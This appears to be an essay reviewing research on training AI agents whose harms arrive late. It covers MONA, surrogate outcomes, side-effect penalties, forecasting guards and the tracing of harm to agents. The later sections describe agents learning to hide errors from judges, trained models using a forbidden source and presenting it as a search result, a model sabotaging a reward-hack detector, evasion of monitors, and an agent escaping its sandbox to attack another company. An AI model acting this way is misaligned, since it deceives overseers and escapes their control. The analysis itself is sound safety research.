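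The strongest argument for using hindsight is that MONA depends on the same judgement that the chatbot learned to corrupt. The false claim that a television has 8K resolution takes one step and makes the purchase look better to the person approving it, so MONA would reinforce the lie unless the overseer checked the claim. Better tools for judges may solve this, but Farquhar and colleagues did not test such tools together with MONA.

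Defenders of MONA can reasonably reply that RLHS stops the chatbot from changing the simulated facts, but not from influencing what the customer does. The agent in the loan experiment used the same kind of influence to steer the frozen decision-maker. If the score for the final outcome is wrong, training with hindsight rewards the agent for steering people towards the wrong outcome.

The two experiments differ mainly in which signal was reliable. In the television shop, the immediate rating was wrong, but the outcome measure correctly tracked whether a customer who needed 8K resolution got it. In the loan environment, the outcome measure wrongly rewarded decisions that matched nationality, and the first-step monitor was closer to what the designers wanted. Neither experiment shows that one kind of feedback is generally safer. A fair comparison would train the same agent both ways on a task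 that allowed both persuasive lies and long reward hacks.

### Ngo's objection and the cost in performance

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues in a 2020 criticism, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, that myopic training makes agents much harder to train without clearly making them safer. A supervisor who scores each action in advance must predict every useful consequence, while ordinary training only requires someone to recognise a good result. For example, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing how the audience responds than from the draft.

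Ngo also shows that a short horizon isn't special in itself. For any approval function M, an engineer can construct a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. An agent that maximises the total of these rewards over a long horizon chooses the same actions as one that maximises M at each step. Whatever it could gain later from reaching a state that the overseer overrates, the second term subtracts now. So far-sighted training can give the same result as MONA.

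This doesn't contradict the MONA experiments, which kept the rewards fixed and changed only whether later ones counted, whereas Ngo's construction changes the rewards to compensate. Together, they suggest that the safety benefit comes from basing the score entirely on the overseer's advance judgement, and that a short horizon is a convenient way to do this. Ngo accepts that the equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with the training process.

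Ngo's more troubling argument concerns manipulation. If an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book to judge the first paragraph. If the planned book contains effective propaganda, a detailed enough prediction would contain it too, and could persuade the supervisor to approve. Ngo thinks a prediction too rough to reproduce the propaganda would also be too rough to train an agent that can carry out complex plans.

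Whether to train agents on late outcomes depends largely on whether rough forecasts are good enough for useful work. Farquhar and colleagues point out that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it, and they found that noisy approval still worked in Camera Dropbox if they lengthened the horizon somewhat. But Camera Dropbox is a small grid, so this result doesn't show whether an overseer could supervise the design of a rocket this way. Ngo concedes that when consequences take decades to appear, somebody must predict them anyway, because nobody can wait that long to train an agent.

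An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less observed reward than one trained on the full return. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected it, so MONA would have discouraged the program from playing it.

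The loss is limited if the overseer scores each action by the immediate reward plus the return that an expert would go on to earn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the best MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state. It can do better because it picks the highest-scoring action at every step, and the expert might not.

They also prove that with perfect estimates of the best possible future reward, MONA finds the best policy for the original reward. But if that reward is flawed, the best policy for it may be one that exploits the flaw. In the database example, an overseer who perfectly predicted which penalties would arrive would approve of switching off the check. The overseer has to predict an action's real benefit and harm, which may differ from its future score.

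### When is each approach preferable?

Training on late outcomes makes most sense when the outcome is easy to recognise, the agent can't influence how people measure it, and the harm is hard to predict. Data corruption that an independent team finds using its own copies of the data would qualify. The company must also be able to tolerate the harmful actions the agent takes before it learns, and the harm must occur often enough for the agent to learn from it.

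MONA is more attractive when the agent could affect its own evaluation, when people can't reliably recognise a bad long-term result, or when even a rare disguised failure would be unacceptable. It needs an overseer who understands the likely consequences of each step and a task for which an ordinary good plan is enough. If the main danger is a persuasive lie in a single answer, MONA offers little protection, so checking the result is more useful.

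A company could also keep some late outcomes out of training and use them only to check the overseer's predictions. In the database example, a later audit would show that the overseer had estimated a 1% risk when the true risk was 30%, and the agent would not be directly rewarded for deceiving the auditors. The company would still get much of the information in late outcomes, but people would have to act on it.

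In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking, and recommended better monitoring first. In the discussion of their blog post, they wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet. Zhao and colleagues' results weaken that argument for long coding tasks, although hidden tests did reveal the problem.

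No laboratory appears to have reported using MONA to train a released model. Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as research towards keeping an AI system's long-term planning understandable to people. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe it as an alternative strategy their team explored, and say that other safety work, such as tools for detecting misuse, has reached production. The MONA paper's core team had moved on to other projects by the time of the online discussion.

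## Can an agent be penalised before the harm arrives?

An overseer who approves actions in advance is forecasting their consequences. Engineers can also fit a predictive model to records of how past actions turned out, and subtract the predicted harm from the agent's reward as soon as the first signs of trouble appear. The agent then gets the penalty within the episode and with almost no discounting, however late the harm would come. But training then favours any action that lowers the predicted harm, including actions that don't reduce the actual harm.

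### Early signs as stand-ins

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome. Cancer trials, for example, often measure tumour shrinkage because survival takes years to observe. In the database example, suppose a scan 20 steps after the migration gives a warning for 60% of quick migrations and 10% of careful ones. In the company's old records, half of the databases with a warning were later corrupted, and none of the others were. Engineers can therefore subtract 50 points for each warning, without waiting to see whether the database is corrupted.

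The expected penalty is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points for the quick method and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the careful one, the same as if every late penalty had arrived. The new penalties also vary less than a rare loss of 100, so for the same number of migrations by each method, the standard error of the measured gap between the methods is 43% smaller.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, extend this to several early measurements at once. Their index is the average late outcome Y among past cases with the same early measurements S and the same background X:

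index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers estimate the index from old data, which must include the late outcome but needn't record what action anyone took. They then run a short experiment and compare the average index after each action. The difference equals the action's effect on the late outcome under three assumptions:

- Among cases with the same background, the choice of action in the experiment is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Choosing at random guarantees this.
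- Once S and X are known, knowing the action doesn't improve the prediction of Y. In other words, the early measurements capture the action's whole effect.
- Early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the old data and in the experiment.

The second assumption, called surrogacy, is the one most often in doubt. Smaller school classes might raise adult earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure, so an index built on test scores would miss part of the benefit. Researchers can't test surrogacy with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the action and the late outcome.

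Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. They hid the late results for one site, Riverside, and fitted the index to three other sites. The first six quarters of data were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), Bernard, Lee and Wang compared surrogate estimates with the results of nine long-running randomised trials in development economics and found that the estimates tended to be too low. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), however, surrogate estimates overstate the real effect if something hidden affects both the early and the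 late measurements.

### When the early sign improves and the outcome gets worse

As a third option, the database agent could use the quick method and then write default values over any rows that would fail the scan. Warnings would drop to 5% of databases, but corruption would rise to 40%, because the overwritten data is lost.

| Method | Chance of a warning | Value according to the forecast | Actual value |
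|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60% | −20 | −20 |
| Careful | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Quick, then overwrite | 5% | 7.5 | −30 |

The forecast was accurate for both original methods, but it ranks the most harmful option, overwriting, first. Surrogacy fails because overwriting damages the data without triggering a warning. An agent that tries all three options equally often will learn to overwrite.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. It can happen even if the action affects the outcome only through the surrogate, as a constructed example of a heart drug shows in Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. For 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a regular heartbeat from 2% to 99%, but a regular heartbeat raises their survival only from 98% to 99%. For the other 30%, the drug lowers the chance of a regular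 heartbeat from 98% to 79%, and these patients almost never survive without one. On average, the drug makes a regular heartbeat 62 points more common, and a regular heartbeat raises survival by 30 points. The drug still lowers survival by 4.9 points:

0.7 × 0.97 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.19 × 0.98 = −0.049

It improves the surrogate mostly in the patients for whom the surrogate hardly matters.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. A better surrogate value must go with a better outcome, the action must not worsen the surrogate at any level, and among cases with the same surrogate value, those that received the action must do at least as well as the rest. Overwriting breaks the last condition because, among databases without a warning, about 40% of the overwritten ones are corrupted and none of the others are. But the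 company can learn this only by waiting for the corruption.

### Why optimisation finds the exceptions

Online platforms have the most experience with such forecasts. They want people to be using the service in six months, but most of their experiments last a few weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

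The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. In both cases, a recommender trained only on the first few weeks would have learned to favour lower-quality content.

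The rarity of reversals in past experiments is only limited reassurance about a trained agent. Suppose 1% of possible changes are reversals, which greatly improve the forecast while making the outcome worse. If an optimiser compares 100 changes and picks the one with the best forecast, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one of them is a reversal, in which case the optimiser will probably choose it. A participant in the workshop described how a platform might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would go up, but it would no longer predict anything.

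Training on a good surrogate index can still be better than training on raw early results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, whereas a policy trained on a surrogate index had similar results to one trained on actual 18-month revenue. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the surrogate-index and 18-month policies had little statistical power.

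Platforms usually stop experiments that look bad, so their long-run records contain mostly changes that looked good or neutral. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this leaves less evidence for checking predicted losses than predicted benefits. They also note that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the early measurements, which breaks the surrogacy assumption. They conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, although even a few can show whether an index works. For the database company, this would mean continuing to audit some old databases and refitting the forecast when it fails, and the agent would keep overwriting rows until the first audit came in.

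### Penalising closeness to a known catastrophe

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) introduced a danger model, which forecasts whether a catastrophe is close, to deal with forgetting. A neural network that has learned to avoid catastrophes stops encountering them, so they gradually disappear from its training data. The network then forgets what it learned and repeats its mistakes. Large penalties don't prevent this, because the network forgets them too.

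Their solution, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that is trained on a permanent store of examples. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the algorithm labels the last k states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The second network learns to output F(s), a score between 0 and 1 for how likely state s is to lead to a catastrophe within k steps. The agent then moves its action values towards

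r + max q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

F works better as an alarm than as an estimate of expected harm, because the algorithm trains it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states even when dangerous ones are rare. If dangerous states make up 1% of the agent's experience, a state that leads to catastrophe 1% of the time will score about 50%.

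Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on two toy problems and three Atari games. In one toy problem, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. An ordinary agent still fell off occasionally as training continued, while agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three Atari games. It also reduced deaths in Asteroids, but the death rate in Seaquest stayed about the same, perhaps because the agent found strategies that traded lives for points.

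When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, some agents with a small number of steps k kept failing. Their danger scores rose only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues used k = 20 instead. For corruption that appears 1,000 steps after a migration, k would have to be at least 1,000. The algorithm would then also label every backup and report in between as dangerous, and penalise the agent again at each one.

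The penalty also provably lowers average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the danger model is accurate, the loss is at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a dangerous state. For λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. The guarantee is much weaker for useful work that always carries some risk, such as migrating databases.

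Later reachability methods also estimate how close an agent is to failure, and the better ones don't need a fixed k. Recent guards for language-model agents forecast the danger in words. But a danger model of this kind can learn only from past catastrophes that somebody has recognised, so it can't protect against the first case of a new harm.

### Comparing the world with one where the agent did nothing

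Side-effect penalties don't need a list of catastrophes. They penalise the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline state, d measures how much worse the actual state is than the baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The main measure of "worse" is how many states the agent can no longer reach. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can never again reach a state in which the vase is intact.

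The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the world as the agent first found it, the agent has a reason to prevent every change, including changes that people want. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another environment, agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and some then put it back to be smashed, because it would have broken without them.

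Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on just the last step. This removes both incentives but misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline, so there is no penalty. When the vase breaks, the baseline starts from a state in which it is already on the belt, so it breaks there too and the agent is still not penalised.

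The repair is to simulate doing nothing from both states and compare everything that follows. For anything of value x, such as having an intact vase, the rollout value of a state is

RVₓ(sₜ) = (1 − γ) × [Vₓ(sₜ) + γVₓ(sₜ₊₁) + γ²Vₓ(sₜ₊₂) + …]

where the later states are those that follow if the agent does nothing from step t onwards. The penalty is the loss in rollout value compared with the baseline, summed over everything of value.

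Let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks. With the vase on the belt, the simulated values are 1, 1, then 0 from there on, so the rollout value is (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². If the agent had left the vase on the table, the rollout value would be 1. The penalty is therefore γ², or 0.98 at γ = 0.99, and the agent receives it immediately after putting the vase on the belt.

For a vase that breaks after D steps, the penalty is γᴰ, so discounting also shrinks the penalty for delayed harm in the simulation. With β = 100, γ = 0.99 and a baseline in which nobody touches the database, the quick migration again scores higher once the delay reaches 251 steps. But engineers could use a γ much closer to 1 in the simulation than in the agent's own returns, because a simulated comparison doesn't add noise from the agent's later work.

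In small grid worlds, agents avoided the sushi, vase and box-pushing problems when their penalties combined this baseline with a measure of lost options. The vase episodes lasted only 20 steps, and the agents had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing. A company's simulator would have to include how the data goes bad, just as it would if a judge were reviewing simulated outcomes.

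Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, if the old database server were about to fail, doing nothing would destroy the data anyway, so the agent would get no penalty for a careless migration.

### Guards that forecast what an agent will do

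Two systems from 2026 forecast harm for language-model agents that use tools. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called Vanguard on 75,180 partial runs. Language models generated the agent's actions and simulated the tools' replies. Another model, GPT-5.5, labelled each partial run as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe and summarised what happened next.

At each step, Vanguard writes a forecast of three to six sentences about what the agent is likely to do next, then judges whether the run is safe. During training, half of the reward for a forecast depended on how well it matched what followed, and half on whether it led to correct judgements. The forecast covers only the rest of the current run, so it leaves out harm that appears afterwards.

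The guard greatly reduced harm in four benchmarks. On LPS-Bench, which tests long computer tasks whose dangers come from poor planning, the guard cut the share of runs that ended badly from 84.2% to 7.5%. When it could read only the first quarter of each run, the share was 49.8%, so its early forecasts were much less useful than its later ones.

Xiong and colleagues don't report how often the guard raised false alarms. On 97 harmless tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo, agents completed 68.0% both with and without the guard, which suggests that false alarms did little to stop agents from completing tasks. With a different balance of training rewards, the average rate of successful attacks across three benchmarks fell from 7.2% to 3.4%, but agents completed only 46.4% of the harmless tasks.

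In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict the next screen and, in general terms, how an action will affect the rest of the task. They don't simulate the steps in between, because errors build up. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main version of Python to get a program running. The program works, but other software that depends on the old version breaks later. They also trained a smaller guard model on about 1,575 predictions from larger models.

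SafePred labelled individual actions correctly 90.6% of the time and flagged 4.5% of safe actions as dangerous. These figures come from attacks that hide malicious instructions in web pages, which Chen and colleagues count as short-term risks. gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that made no forecast, was almost as accurate (89.4%) and had fewer false alarms (2.5%).

The evidence on delayed harm is thin. Chen and colleagues selected 44 tasks with long-term risks, such as storing passwords in plain text. Agents followed the safety rules on 41 of them without a guard and on all 44 with SafePred. Agents given a simple safety prompt also followed the rules on all 44, but completed only one task. The paper reports a 35.0% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, which is the same as its rate on the full benchmark, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge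 that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

### Blocking an action or training against it

Neither paper uses its guard's output to penalise an agent during training. Vanguard blocks actions it classifies as unsafe, and SafePred prompts the agent for a different action or a new plan. Xiong and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the guard, not the agent.

Turning a guard's warnings into penalties would give the agent immediate feedback about late harm, but the guard's errors would matter more. At SafePred's false-alarm rate, an agent that took 100 safe actions would receive 4.5 undeserved penalties on average, and the easiest way to avoid them would be to do less. Missed harms would be worse. If a guard only blocks actions, missing a harmful one doesn't change the agent's policy. But if the guard's forecast is part of the reward, training makes the missed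 action more likely, just as it taught the database agent to overwrite the rows that would have triggered a warning.

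## Do agents learn to favour harm that cannot be traced to them?

A late penalty affects training only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to the agent. The tracing probability, q, is the chance that somebody links a harm that has occurred to the agent responsible and penalises that agent. On average, the agent bears a fraction qγᴰ of the full penalty, where γ is the discount factor and D is the delay.

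In the database example, the quick method beats the careful one when this fraction falls below 0.08. Without discounting, the agent therefore learns the quick method if the company traces less than 8% of corruption. With discounting, poorer tracing shortens the delay at which the two methods break even. At γ = 0.99, this delay is 251 steps if the company traces every case, 182 if it traces half and 91 if it traces a fifth.

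Tracing slightly more than 8% may not be enough in practice. At q = 0.1 and γ = 1, the careful method is better by only half a point, and the few penalties that arrive are large and erratic. Putting that gap two standard errors above zero would take about 5,450 migrations by each method, compared with about 20 if the company traced everything.

### When the larger harm costs the agent less

Suppose the agent runs out of storage and has to delete something. Deleting this week's reports does 20 points of damage, and the company traces it to the agent 90% of the time because people notice at once that the reports are gone. Deleting the only copy of some old records does 100 points of damage, but nobody will look for them for years, so the company traces the loss to the agent only 10% of the time.

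| What the agent deletes | Harm | Tracing probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| This week's reports | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| The only copy of old records | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

Training favours deleting the records, which saves the agent 8 points but does the company 80 points more harm. An agent has this incentive whenever an action lowers the probability of tracing by a larger factor than it increases the harm. Here, deleting the records lowers the probability by a factor of 9 and increases the harm by a factor of 5.

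Late harms probably have a low chance of being traced to the agent, because by the time the damage appears, the company may have deleted its logs, replaced the agent and changed the database many times for other reasons.

### How training could produce the preference

Training could lead an agent to favour harm that is hard to trace, even if the agent has no representation of tracing. Suppose each harmful shortcut earns the agent 2 points and does 10 points of damage, which are deducted only if the company traces the damage to the shortcut. If the company traces one kind of shortcut 90% of the time and another kind 5% of the time, the first is worth an average of 2 − 9 = −7 points to the agent and the second 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Training therefore removes the first kind and reinforces the second.

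If the agent ends up taking 100 of the hard-to-trace shortcuts, the number the company traces falls from 47.5 a month to 5. The company would see an improvement of almost 90%, although the agent is doing just as much damage as before.

An agent that had earned reward from many different untraced harms might learn a general rule, such as that harm is acceptable when nobody can connect it to the agent, and apply it to tasks it never met in training. To conceal harm deliberately, the agent would have to recognise that somebody could trace the harm and act to make that less likely.

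All three can produce the same behaviour in a single task, so observing an untraced harm doesn't reveal which one caused it. If selection alone is responsible, the agent should repeat only the harms that training happened to reward, but an agent that deliberately conceals harm could evade a new tracing method the first time it encounters it.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

The best theoretical support for selection comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which studies training on human feedback when the agent observes everything and the judge observes only part of it. The judge scores each run based on what they believe probably happened. Training then favours the policy that looks best to the judge on average, which may not be the best policy.

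One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. In a version with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 20 points and a failed one −10, or −15 if the agent hides the failure, because repairs then take longer. Not trying is worth 0. Installation succeeds 70% of the time. If the log contains no message, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried.

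| Policy | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 11 | 11 |
| Hide errors | 13.1 | 9.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors. It would stop only if the judge believed that more than two-thirds of empty logs meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's policy looks better than the truly best policy and makes the judge overestimate its results more than the best policy would. They also define overjustification, in which an agent sacrifices real value to stop the judge from underestimating its results. In their second example, the judge distrusts silence, so the agent learns to produce long, unwanted logs.

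They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal one doesn't look best, then the agent must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge observes. How good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals the judge's average overestimation minus the average underestimation. This difference must be larger for the chosen policy than for the optimal one, because the chosen policy looks better but is worse. The judge must therefore overestimate the chosen policy more, or underestimate it less, than the optimal one.

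The theorem calls a policy "deceptive" if it systematically causes false beliefs because doing so earns a higher score. This doesn't require intent, since selection alone can produce such a policy. The paper's experiments are tiny simulations with a synthetic judge. In the error-hiding example, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing the software openly exactly where the theory predicted.

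If engineers know what the judge believes, they can sometimes correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where ordinary training had failed, and the agent learned the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer.

### A later test with language models

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, SearchQA, agents answered questions by searching and could also use a forbidden source that contained the correct answers. The reward depended only on the final answer, so q was zero for using the forbidden source.

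| Model | Forbidden use before training | Forbidden use after training | Correct without forbidden source, before | Correct without forbidden source, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 15.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that training can make a rare prohibited act nearly universal when the judge cannot see it. The three models hardly ever broke the rule before training, so their initial behaviour doesn't explain the result.

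Li and colleagues describe a rise to nearly 100% on all their tasks, but their figures show it only in SearchQA. In a shopping task, the models used restricted tools more than once per episode before training and less often afterwards. In a role-playing task, agents had to answer for a mistake or a hidden motive that only they knew about. The rate of deception rose from 88% to 93% for Gemma but fell from 69% to 31% for the larger Qwen model.

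These experiments test whether a judge could see an act, not whether anybody later traced a harm to it, and using a forbidden source does no damage by itself. It is reasonable to extend the SearchQA result to a database that fails six months later, because the reward omits the relevant fact in both cases, but nobody has directly shown that the result carries over.

### Is there evidence of anything more deliberate?

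There is less evidence that this behaviour generalises to other tasks. A direct test would vary the probability that harm is traced to the agent while training it on one task, then measure its behaviour on an unrelated task where tracing is also uncertain. Neither paper reports such a test. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which reward hacking generalised to wider misbehaviour. That result makes the idea plausible but does not isolate the role of tracing.

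After training in SearchQA, Gemma used the forbidden source and presented the answer as an ordinary search result in 14.6% of cases, and the two Qwen models did so in 5–7%. This looks like concealment, but the reward didn't penalise agents for admitting what they had done, so hiding it earned no extra reward. The agents may just have written their answers in the usual format. Agents in these experiments also sometimes learned to get past a monitor that stayed fixed while they trained.

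There is a clearer case in the MacDiarmid work, where engineers asked a model to write a detector for reward hacking. The detector looked credible, but according to Li and colleagues, the model deliberately designed it to miss subtle exploits. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of its o1 model, which sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. Both cases are evidence that models can mislead people on purpose, in the loose sense in which a model has purposes. Neither shows that an agent chose one harm over another because it would be harder to trace.

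In the SearchQA experiment, training taught agents to favour acts that the judge couldn't see. It is still an open question whether they also learn to seek out untraceable harm as such.

### What companies do when liability arrives late

Companies have faced a similar incentive for decades. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. The damages can be enormous, and the long delay gives a company many ways to avoid paying them, such as moving the dangerous work into a separate small company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules to large changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors of the US economy.

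In 1973, for example, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned. Kepone contaminated the plant and the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), which recounts the case, also examines toxic spills between 1987 and 1995 for a wider pattern. Some US states held polluters liable for clean-up costs even if they had taken due care, a rule known as strict liability, while others required proof of negligence. Strict liability appeared to reduce the severity of spills only after Alberini and Austin accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that companies moved riskier production to smaller firms,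 and concluded that this was probably widespread.

More recent studies have similar findings. Akey and Appel found that stronger legal protection for parent companies led their subsidiaries to emit 5–9% more toxic pollution, apparently because they invested less in reducing it. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that toxic emissions tended to be 39% higher with every extra level in a company's hierarchy, though companies also add levels for reasons unrelated to pollution.

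The oil industry provides a counterexample. According to *Liability and organizational choice* (2002), oil companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill increased their potential liability. A contractor that is nearly insolvent has little reason to be careful, and its accidents can cost the company that hired it more than contracting out saves.

In the Kepone case, q was low even though regulators knew who was responsible, because they couldn't collect. Something similar could happen if the database agent delegated each migration to a temporary helper agent. The company might trace the corruption to the helper, but if the helper no longer existed, no penalty would reach the database agent.

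This history is evidence of how informed decision-makers act when liability comes late and can be avoided. It is indirect evidence about trained agents, because managers understand the law and plan around it, while an agent may only repeat what earned reward.

### Dividing blame among several agents

Tracing becomes harder when many agents contribute to one result. Suppose a company splits each corruption penalty equally among a team of n agents. An agent that uses the quick method still gains 2 points but bears only 1/n of the extra 25 points of expected harm. Even if the company traces every case to the team, the quick method gives the agent a higher expected score when the team has 13 or more agents. If the company traces only half the cases, this happens with seven or more.

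The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in human teams in 1982. He proved that if a team's members divide all of its output among themselves, and nobody can observe their individual efforts, no way of dividing it gives all of them the right incentive to work. Someone outside the team must be able to impose penalties totalling more than the loss.

Because a trained agent's penalty is only a number, engineers can easily deduct the full 100 points from every agent for any corruption the team causes. This restores the careful method's 23-point advantage, but it also makes each agent's score depend on the other agents' luck. With 13 agents doing one migration each, detecting that advantage with the same confidence as before would take about 280 migrations by each method instead of about 20.

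Comparing the result with what would have happened without one of the agents can reduce this noise. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a mathematics problem. They scored the Thinker by subtracting the Solver's result when working alone from the pair's result. A Thinker that contributes nothing therefore gets no credit, whereas a shared reward would credit it whenever the Solver succeeded.

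With the training algorithm GRPO, the method raised accuracy on the MATH500 test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for the four models tested. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 25% to 35% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. The method also needs extra runs, and it can't assess the Solver by removing it, because that leaves no answer to score.

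These experiments measure success at mathematics. When the outcome is harm, removing one agent at a time can fail to blame the agents responsible. Suppose two agents each delete a backup file by mistake, and either deletion would have been enough to lose the data. The data would still have been lost without either one of them, so each gets zero blame for a loss of 100 points. The Shapley value would assign 50 to each. Under the removal method, an agent could escape blame whenever another was likely to do the same damage, which could well happen when a company runs many copies of one model.

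Li, Tian and colleagues also tried letting the two models rate their own contribution and each other's. An independent check of the answer still supplied the main reward of +1 or −1, and the ratings could shift it only slightly. That limit is sensible, because an agent that helps assign blame has some control over how likely harm is to be traced to it.

### Finding the agent and the step

Before engineers can penalise one agent in a team, they have to work out which one made the mistake. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and asked language models to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably do better.

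At those rates, the agent would do better with the quick method unless the company noticed enough of the corruption. If the penalty goes to whichever agent the analysis names, the company has to notice more than about 15% of corruption to keep the overall tracing probability above 8%. If the penalty goes only to the step the analysis names, the company has to notice more than 56%. The logs in that benchmark also recorded failures that were apparent when the task ended. A failure that appears six months later would normally be harder to explain, because the log of the original run doesn't contain it.

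### Tracing an agent to its owner

An agent may also harm people outside the company that runs it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that the victim then sees what the agent did but not which account controls it. The company that hosts the underlying model has records of the account but doesn't see what the agent did in the outside world.

In one reported case from 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

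Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency, place distinctive content where the agent will read it, then ask model providers to search their logs from a narrow period for that content. The simplest marker is a unique reference code. If the operator might try to avoid identification, the body instead uses a random combination of ordinary features, such as the topic and tone of a message.

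A combination of features can identify an agent even if each feature is common. Suppose five features each appear independently in 10% of ordinary sessions. If a search requires all five, about one unrelated session in 100,000 will match. If it requires only any three, to allow for some features being lost, about one in 120 will.

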